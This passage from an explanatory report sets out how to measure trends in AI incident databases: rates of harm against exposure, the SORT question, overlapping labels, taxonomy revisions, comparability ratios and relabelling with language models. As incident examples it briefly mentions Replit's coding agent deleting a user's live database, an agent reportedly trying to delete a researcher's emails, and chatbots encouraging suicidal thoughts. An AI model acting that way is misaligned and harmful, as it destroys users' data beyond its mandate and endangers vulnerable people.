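The share recorded is small because a harm must get through several steps before it enters a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If 70% of harms got through each step, only 12% would be recorded. Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are far more likely to be recorded than, say, those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes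 in a country with little English-language press. Jiao and colleagues add that slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

The share also changes over time. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes an opposite effect, in which journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine.

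Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes a count of AIID incidents from 2025 in which ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. ChatGPT had about half of the mentions of these four products but at least 60% of visits to the main generative AI sites, so it may have appeared less often than its rivals relative to use. Most of the records did not include the name of any AI system.

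Some publishers report shares instead of counts. The OECD says on AIM's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, describes the share as stable. This share doesn't measure danger, because a wave of stories about AI investment would lower it without preventing any harm. The yearly proportions on MIT's incident tracker have a similar limitation. If fraud records triple, the share for discrimination can fall even while more people suffer discrimination. MIT describes the trends as only indicative in the tracker's notes.

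### Miles driven and deepfakes made

Self-driving cars are the easiest case because miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. US operators have to report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from just over nine per million miles to about five and a half.

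Even here, the denominator is partly guesswork. The industry's published totals stop in May 2025, so the 2025 estimate scales up the mileage milestones of Waymo, the largest operator, using two figures for its market share.

The AIID's count of self-driving incidents cannot be used to gauge the number of crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly count with the collisions that companies testing self-driving cars must report to California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, did not produce a statistically significant match. The AIID does not try to collect every minor collision, so the weak match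 is not a criticism of its editors.

There is no agreed unit for calculating the rate of harm from deepfakes. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, suggests three candidates: the number of synthetic files, the number of people exposed to them, and the number of settings in which a file could do harm. The choice can determine whether the rate rises or falls. For example, if harm grows fivefold while the number of files grows tenfold and the number of viewers doubles, harm per file halves but harm per viewer rises by 150%.

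Abraham and colleagues had to use a substitute, the number of stars that eight deepfake projects had received on GitHub. Programmers share code on GitHub and use stars as a kind of bookmark, so stars measure interest in free tools and leave out anyone who pays for a voice-cloning service. The researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk.

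### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices explicit by starting with a precisely worded question. It has four parts, which they abbreviate as SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it in

For autonomous vehicles, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles driven on US public roads in each calendar year.

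The analyst then estimates harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) separately for two periods. The best source is a direct measurement, such as official crash reports. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range, and gives no estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Incident databases mainly supply a minimum, because the true harm can't be lower than what they have recorded. The change in harm per unit of exposure is

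(*H*₂ / *H*₁) / (*E*₂ / *E*₁)

A result below 1 means that harm grew more slowly than exposure. Together with the direction of exposure, this gives one of five results:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
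| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current strategy |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is unknown, flat or too uncertain | | Better data |

The names need care. Self-driving cars come out as "mitigating", although the number of crashes nearly doubled.

Each part of a SORT question sets a condition on a different attribute, so finding matching records means searching by all of them at once. The MIT domain tree does not support this because it has no branches for the country, the year or what the user was doing. A researcher would have to open the nearest subdomain and read everything in it. AIM has separate filters for country, date, type of harm and the AI system's task, and the team used them to narrow its search. But filters cover only the attributes their designers anticipated. Neither AIM nor the AIID has a field for whether a user was seeking help with suicidal thoughts,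 so a language model had to find that in the text.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The team's main case compares the number of conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The team searched the AIID with a script that passes each record to a language model. The model checks whether the subject and the risk event match the question and outputs lower and upper figures for the number of harms. The script adds up these figures for the full matches, and the table compares the results with the team's own estimates.

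| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID records that fully match | 2 | 12 |
| Harms counted in those AIID records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| AIM entries that fully match | 8 | 77 |
| AIM cases after removing duplicates and summaries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |

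Six of the AIID's 12 records for 2025 describe individual people, three describe safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful replies, and three summarise many cases. Two of the summaries account for almost all the harms counted. One is about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about harmful chatbot characters. Counting records therefore gives a sixfold rise from 2024, and counting harms gives a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Neither is credible as a trend. The script's rules require at least three full matches in each period, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

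The team built its estimates from other sources:

1. It took ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled them up to cover other chatbots and assumed that 18% were in the US. That gave about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. It multiplied these by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. It multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests, which it put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

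Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%. To allow for error, the team ran simulations in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

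The "mitigating" classification depends almost entirely on the third step. If OpenAI's newer models had done no better in its tests, harm would have grown at the same rate as exposure and the case would have been unclassifiable. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots also may not have improved at the same pace. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion apps such as Character.AI, since most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers.

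In a very small test, the matching script agreed with human raters on full matches at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. It was weaker at recognising the risk event in the car cases, where its kappa with the raters was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between the raters. The team reports no agreement score for the number of harms per record, even though that step produced the range from 10,014 to 110,025.

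The same method was inconclusive for investment scams that use deepfakes. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but there was no count of scam attempts. The researchers thought it more likely than not that attempts had grown faster than losses, but they left the case unclassified.

### How labels change the totals

Labels can distort a total even when the records are sound. In the count that Voice&Data describes, 179 of 346 incidents involved deepfakes and 132 were fraud, of which 107 relied on deepfakes. Adding the two categories gives 311, but there were only 179 + 132 − 107 = 204 separate incidents. An analyst could report them in four ways:

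| Rule | Deepfakes | Fraud | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label | 179 | 132 | 311 |
| Split incidents with both labels equally | 125.5 | 78.5 | 204 |
| One label each, deepfakes first | 179 | 25 | 204 |
| One label each, fraud first | 72 | 132 | 204 |

Fraud is the larger category under the last rule and the smaller one under the others. The categories overlap because "deepfake" is a technique and "fraud" is a purpose. With a separate field for each, the 107 would fall in one cell of a table of techniques by purposes.

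Some fields, such as type of harm, need several values. For these, a database should publish the number of records next to the label counts and give percentages of records (here 52% and 38%), which readers will not expect to add up to 100%. It should also report the average number of labels per record, because if more thorough labelling raises that average from 1.5 to 2, the category totals rise by a third overall, even with no new incidents.

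Residual categories such as "other" can hide cases that belong in a named category. Six of the search filters on the OECD's monitor include "Other". Suppose a database has 20 incidents under fraud and 30 under "other" in one year, then 35 under fraud and 15 under "other" in the next. If labellers use "other" when they are unsure, the true number of frauds could be between 20 and 50 in the first year and between 35 and 50 in the second, so fraud may not have risen.

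Empty cells are just as ambiguous. In the comparison by Abraham and colleagues, the AIID listed no self-driving incidents in 54% of months, while California had at least one collision every month. An empty cell in an incident database should therefore be labeled "none recorded" instead of zero.

### Fields that would help

Three fields would repair much of this:

- **Number of people affected**, as a range, with a note on whether someone counted, estimated or merely alleged it.
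- **Type of record**: one event, a group of events, a test, or a summary of many cases. With this field, the chatbot study could have set aside the summaries without reading them.
- **Scale of deployment**: how many people used the system, or how often, over a stated period.

The OECD's reporting form has optional fields for the amount of harm and the breadth of deployment. But a deployment field in an incident record covers only systems that have had an incident, so a widely used system with no recorded failures would be missing from the denominator. A separate table would work better, with one row for each system and period, linked to incidents by the system's name or identifier.

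The table would also have to state its unit. In health care, Santoro distinguishes between AI outputs, clinicians' decisions made with AI advice, and patient encounters in which AI plays any part. If a hospital had 10 injuries in 1,000 stays, and each stay triggered 200 outputs, the rate would be one injury per 100 stays or one per 20,000 outputs, and a company would prefer to publish the second because it looks lower.

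One objection is that the new fields would mostly be blank, because such data are rarely public. Santoro notes that employers do not have to disclose when AI screens job applicants, and that vendors do not publish screening volumes. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies became less transparent in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclose about the effects of their products after release. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to get denominators is to work with the organisations that use the systems. Even the name of the system is often missing. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a register of cyberattacks involving AI, names the model in only 119 of its 289 records.

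This is a good reason not to make editors of news-based databases fill in the fields, but a weaker reason to leave the fields out. A single percentage from OpenAI made the chatbot estimate possible, and blank fields show regulators which figures to ask for. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions and their yearly total of autonomous miles. Regulators could similarly ask for yearly totals of chatbot conversations or automated hiring decisions, without collecting personal data. That would not work for deepfakes, which people can make anonymously with free software, so those estimates would have to come from surveys of the public.

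## Keeping categories usable as AI changes

Yearly totals are comparable only if every year's records use the same categories, which is difficult because AI changes quickly. Fixed categories gradually stop fitting new incidents, but if a database revises them, its old and new totals measure different things.

Sidhu and colleagues list keeping categories usable as AI changes among the field's open problems. Their example is a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Most incidents would now fall under "other", making the taxonomy nearly useless for searching or counting.

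CSET's taxonomy shows an early stage of the problem. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the suggested entries for the AI methods field include decision trees, clustering and random forests, but not transformers or generative AI. Annotators can type in anything, so newer methods don't all end up under "other". But if one writes "LLM" and another writes "transformer", software will count two methods until someone merges them.

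### What revisions did to older labels

The MIT repository has changed mainly by growing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), version 1 appeared in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Three later versions added 13, 9 and 9 frameworks, bringing the total to 74 in December 2025. The risks announced with each version add up to about 1,870, but Slattery and colleagues count 1,725, so either the rounded figures are imprecise or the team removed some entries.

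The categories changed much less. The seven domains remained, and the 23 subdomains became 24 when the team added multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues describe an update procedure for finding and coding new documents, with no step for rereading old ones. Unless the team reread them separately, a multi-agent risk copied from a 2023 paper may still be filed under security. That could partly explain why only 7% of the frameworks have a risk in the new subdomain.

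In September 2026, the AI Incident Database still described the MIT taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, and its MIT labels did not include the new multi-agent subdomain. People therefore could not use those labels to find multi-agent incidents in the database.

CSET replaced its taxonomy outright, and the AIID's list of taxonomies no longer includes the first edition. For the second edition, confusingly named CSETv1, two annotators independently classified each incident they labeled, and others reviewed the results. This labeling was more careful but, unlike the first edition's, did not cover every incident.

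In 2021, McGregor invited readers to look up incidents that had harmed social or political systems. The second edition changed the questions too, and the closest one is now whether an incident violated human rights, civil liberties, civil rights or democratic norms. YouTube's reported promotion of election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result easily fits the older category, but it is debatable whether it violated a democratic norm. Someone would therefore have to reread the reports to convert the old answers into new ones.

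In June 2025, the MIT tracker changed its severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5. This affected every rating, because eleven values do not map neatly onto five. The scale has also grown from 10 types of harm to 13. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page lists the additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

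The new types should affect the old ratings less than the new range did, because each type of harm has its own score. An incident can gain a score for psychological harm and keep its score for financial loss. But the tracker's June 2026 pilot rated only the original ten types, so its agreement figures do not cover the three new ones. Rating psychological and epistemic harm requires interpretation, and the tool's ratings had differed most from people's where interpretation was needed.

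The AIID's vocabulary changed on 1 October 2026, when the second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide added or clarified tags for AI agents, coding assistants, kinds of synthetic media and harmed interests such as privacy. Editors use the tags for new incidents. When they edit an old record for another reason, they can add a missing tag if the evidence is clear, but they do not have to research which system was involved.

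This is reasonable for a small team, but it will distort trends. If 40 agent incidents happened in 2025 and editors eventually tag 30% of them, the database will show 12. If 60 happen in 2027 and editors tag 95%, it will show 57. Recorded agent incidents will then have risen almost fivefold, although actual incidents rose by only 50%.

### Which fields go stale first

These revisions suggest that fields age at different speeds.

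| Field | Speed of ageing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method or technology | Fast | CSET's suggested methods omit generative AI; the AIID has had to expand its vocabulary for agents and coding assistants |
| Autonomy | Fairly fast | CSET's three levels do not fit Replit's agent, which took instructions from a user who could not stop it in time |
| Stage in the system's life | Moderate | Developers now retrain and update systems after release, which blurs "before" and "after" deployment |
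| Type of harm | Slow | The tracker kept all ten original types when it added three |
| Sector, place and people affected | Slow | Incidents from 2026 still occur mostly in familiar settings |

The 148 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 support the last row. They took place in courts, schools, newsrooms and an operating theatre, and on public roads. A taxonomy designer could have listed these settings in 2021, but not ChatGPT, Grok or the OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails. Atherton's themes also recur from one roundup to the next, and most describe a purpose or harm, such as scams or sexual imagery, rather than a technology.

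Even the fields that change slowly do still change. Jiao and colleagues had to add lower-level harms for children, and CSET's list of protected characteristics depends partly on US law, which legislators can amend. The evidence covers only a few schemes over about five years, but it suggests putting harm and sector in the permanent core of a schema and technology in a list that editors expect to revise.

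Medicine made a similar change over a longer period. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases grouped transport accidents by the type of vehicle. The tenth revision groups them by the injured person, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or car occupant. A new kind of vehicle that hits a pedestrian therefore needs no new top-level group.

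Careful wording can also keep a technology category usable for longer. Atherton and McGregor apply the AI agent tag only to systems that demonstrably carry out several consequential steps using tools, permissions or delegated authority, and they tell editors to ignore marketing labels. A definition based on what a system did can remain useful after calling products "agents" goes out of fashion. Product names are less reliable because a company may use the same name for a very different system four years later, so a record also needs the version.

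### A new value or a new branch

Supporters of facets argue that they are easier to adapt to change because a designer can revise one list and leave the others alone. Interacting AI systems are a useful test because CSET and MIT handled them differently. CSET's second edition has a separate question on whether the AI was interacting with another AI. The question still works, although its guidance, which describes such interactions as very rare and gives the example of two autonomous vehicles in a crash, is out of date. The MIT tree had no such question, so the team had to add subdomain 7.6.

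In a hypothetical database, ten incidents involve interacting agents. Labellers have put six under domain 7 (AI system safety) and four under domain 2 (privacy and security). Moving all ten to subdomain 7.6 adds four incidents to domain 7 and removes four from domain 2, although the incidents themselves haven't changed. Answering "yes" to CSET's question for the same ten incidents changes no other total.

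A hierarchical taxonomy can add a category with few other changes if its upper levels stay the same. The MIT team put the new subdomain after 7.5, so it did not have to renumber any existing category in domain 7. If all ten incidents moved into the new subdomain had come from domain 7, every domain total would also have stayed the same.

The tenth revision of the disease classification supports both arguments. It split the single code for a heart attack into six codes by site, and adding the six together recovers the old category. But it also moved transient ischaemic attacks, which briefly interrupt the brain's blood supply, from the chapter on circulatory diseases to the one on nervous system diseases. That changed the totals for both chapters, so moving a category in a tree disrupts the statistics more than splitting one does.

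Facets are therefore most useful for changes that cut across branches. Agents and deepfakes can be involved in fraud, security attacks and misinformation, so giving them their own branch in a tree means moving incidents out of several other branches. A new kind of harm more often fits under an existing one, in which case a tree works just as well.

A facet can fail when the question behind it goes out of date. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing facet simplifies how developers work, since developers release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles. If an update in March causes harm in April, the harm comes after the first release but also results from further development. Adding a fourth value would not solve this, and the team might have to replace the question, though the counts for entity and intent would continue unbroken.

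Facets also do not remove the need to relabel old incidents. Adding "during testing" to the timing list takes a minute, but someone still has to reread the incidents under "before deployment" and "after deployment" to find those that happened during testing. And a question is useful only if annotators keep answering it for new incidents. CSET's annotators stopped in June 2024, before most of the agent incidents that their question about interacting systems would have identified.

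### Identifiers, versions and "other"

The easiest protection is to keep a record's identity separate from its labels. Incident 1152 in the AIID refers to Replit's coding agent deleting a user's live database, whichever subdomain it is assigned to. A database can store each label as its own row, with the incident number, the taxonomy and its version, the value, the labeller and the date. Revisions then add rows without overwriting any, so a researcher can still rebuild a 2025 chart with the labels used at the time. For the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, such a log would show when and why the label for the responsible entity changed from "Other" to "AI".

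The date of a data export also matters, because incident totals for past years can change. The AIID's mid-2026 additions include events it dates to 2020, 2022 and 2023, so the totals for those years have grown since 2025. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging two entities, such as two spellings of a company's name, can change totals without any new incident. They advise researchers to record the export date.

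Categories also need permanent identifiers. When designers drop a category, they should retire its number, because reusing it can cause confusion, as MIT's two meanings of "4.2" already do.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative logs and dates each version of its repository. Its *Repository Updates* (2024) post announced an update for every quarter of 2025, including any changes to risk definitions, but the team released only two new versions that year. It now reviews new documents twice a year and has promised to say so on its website if it stops.

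Old figures also persist after an update. The announcement of version 4 ends with a standard description of the repository that still gives version 3's totals of 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants to check its pages before giving exact counts or version numbers, which is good advice for people too.

A change of wording can be harder to spot than a new category. On the MIT website, "other" in the entity facet covers risks with some other or ambiguous cause. The March 2026 paper uses the same label but also includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI, so a labeller following the paper would put more cases in that category. Version notes should mark every category as unchanged, reworded, split, merged, moved or new, so that users know which data series they can continue.

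The share of records filed under "other" can show when the categories need revising. The MIT team used this signal when it built its domains, adding categories for the risks that did not fit. Database maintainers can do the same by tracking the share among each quarter's new records and reading the "other" records when it rises.

Of the 1,725 risks in the repository, the team could not code 245 under the causal taxonomy. For 136 of these, the source gave too little information, and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk, including an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation". Most of these risks therefore went uncoded because the sources were vague, and new categories would not have helped.

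Changes in small counts can also be due to chance. Suppose "other" rises from 7 to 13 incidents between two batches of 148, the size of Atherton's roundup. A difference that large would occur about one time in six even if the underlying share had not changed.

The share of incidents labelled "other" can also stay low when the categories no longer fit new incidents. The MIT domain taxonomy has no "other" domain, and labellers choose the most relevant category available, so new kinds of incident end up in whichever category is vaguest. Some of them may be in "Lack of capability or robustness", which includes the Replit case, so editors should also check a sample of incidents from the largest categories.

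### Coding the same cases twice

When a revision is unavoidable, a database can measure its effect by labelling the same cases under both schemes. US health statisticians have done this for decades because the disease classification has changed about once every ten years since 1900. For the switch from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, they took a large sample of death certificates from 1996 and coded each under both. As Anderson and colleagues explain, they then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause of death:

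comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

Multiplying an old total by the ratio gives an estimate of what that total would have been under the new revision. The following ratios come from a table published by the State of Michigan.

| Cause of death | Ratio | 1,000 old deaths become |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Heart disease | 0.99 | 990 |
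| Cancer | 1.01 | 1,010 |
| Kidney disease | 1.23 | 1,230 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | 1,550 |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 0.70 | 700 |

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* applies a more precise ratio, 0.6982, to pneumonia and influenza. This converts the 2,897 such deaths counted in 1998 under the old revision to 2,023. Without the ratio, a reader could have mistaken a drop of about 870 deaths for medical progress.

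Most of that drop came from a change in the rule for choosing between categories. A death certificate can list several conditions, and coders select one as the underlying cause. The tenth revision treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so coders select it less often. Incident databases that allow one category per record have the same weakness. If MIT changed how labellers choose the "most relevant" domain, its totals could shift as much as if it had changed the domains.

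Conversion can also show that an apparent rise is not real. In an example from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services, recorded deaths from septicaemia (blood poisoning) rose by nearly a fifth, from about 320 in 1998 to 376 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the conversion ratio of 1.19 gives 379, so deaths were almost unchanged.

An incident database could use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose editors label 300 incidents under both the old and new schemes, and the security category falls from 60 to 45 because 20 incidents leave it and five enter. The ratio is 0.75, so an old total of 200 becomes 150. But with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, which gives a range of about 124 to 181 for the converted total.

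The ratio has three further limits. It corrects totals but does not show which incidents moved, so it does not help someone searching for cases. It cannot handle a category with no old equivalent, such as multi-agent risks, because the old total is zero. It assumes that the mix of cases is similar from year to year, which is less true of AI incidents than of causes of death. A ratio calculated from 2022 incidents, few of which involved agents, could be badly wrong for 2026.

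Sampling records from before and after the change would reduce the last problem. In *Pneumonia Hospitalization Coding Changes*, researchers took 500 records from the year before a hospital adopted new codes in October 2015 and 500 from the year after, then recoded each set under the other system. An incident database could sample every year the same way, and should do so while people who know the old scheme are still available.

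### Relabelling everything with a language model

Language models make it possible to relabel a whole archive instead of converting its totals. One reason Mylius gave for building the tool behind the MIT tracker was that it could bring records classified by people under different schemes into a single scheme. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now plans to relabel every AIID incident with a newly chosen model and revised instructions.

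This works only if the database has kept its sources. The AIID stores the text of each report, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to remove menus and advertisements but never to paraphrase or "improve" the story. A model can therefore search old reports for answers to new questions, but it cannot recover facts the reporters left out.

The new risk is that labels will change because the labeller has changed. In the MIT pilot's repeated runs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. If those rates held for the 1,366 incidents in the AIID in March 2026, a second run with identical instructions would change about 80 labels in each field with Opus and about 420 with Haiku. Random changes partly cancel out in the totals, but a reader who repeated a search would find some cases missing and others in their place.

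Replacing one model with another can cause a larger, one-sided shift. A model may repeat its own ratings 94% of the time and still consistently rate harms higher than its predecessor did. In the pilot, four models did worse than chance on EU risk levels, and switching between one of them and a good model could abruptly change how many incidents are charted as high-risk. A newer model may also have learned from its training data how an old case ended, and use facts that are not in the reports.

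If a database uses a new model to label only new incidents, the resulting shift in labels will look like a sudden change in the incidents themselves on the date of the switch. Relabelling every incident at once avoids this, but it changes figures that people have already cited, so the database should keep the old labels available.

It should also test the new model and the new taxonomy separately on the same sample. For example, editors could label 300 incidents three more times and compare each set with the original labels:

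1. The old model with the old taxonomy changes 18 labels, which is the noise from running it again.
2. The new model with the old taxonomy changes 45, so the new model accounts for roughly 27 more.
3. The new model with the new taxonomy changes 75, so the new categories account for roughly another 30.

In this example, only about 40% of the changes would come from the revision that the editors intended.

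The test requires access to the old model, which a company may withdraw. A database could avoid this problem by using a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, such as Kimi K2.5, one of the two strongest models in the MIT pilot. Researchers could then reproduce the labels years later, though this would not make the labels more accurate.

The MIT team will also need to add regularly to the human-labelled incidents it plans to keep for checking the tool. A model could keep a perfect score on incidents from 2025 while mislabelling a kind of failure that first appeared in 2027.
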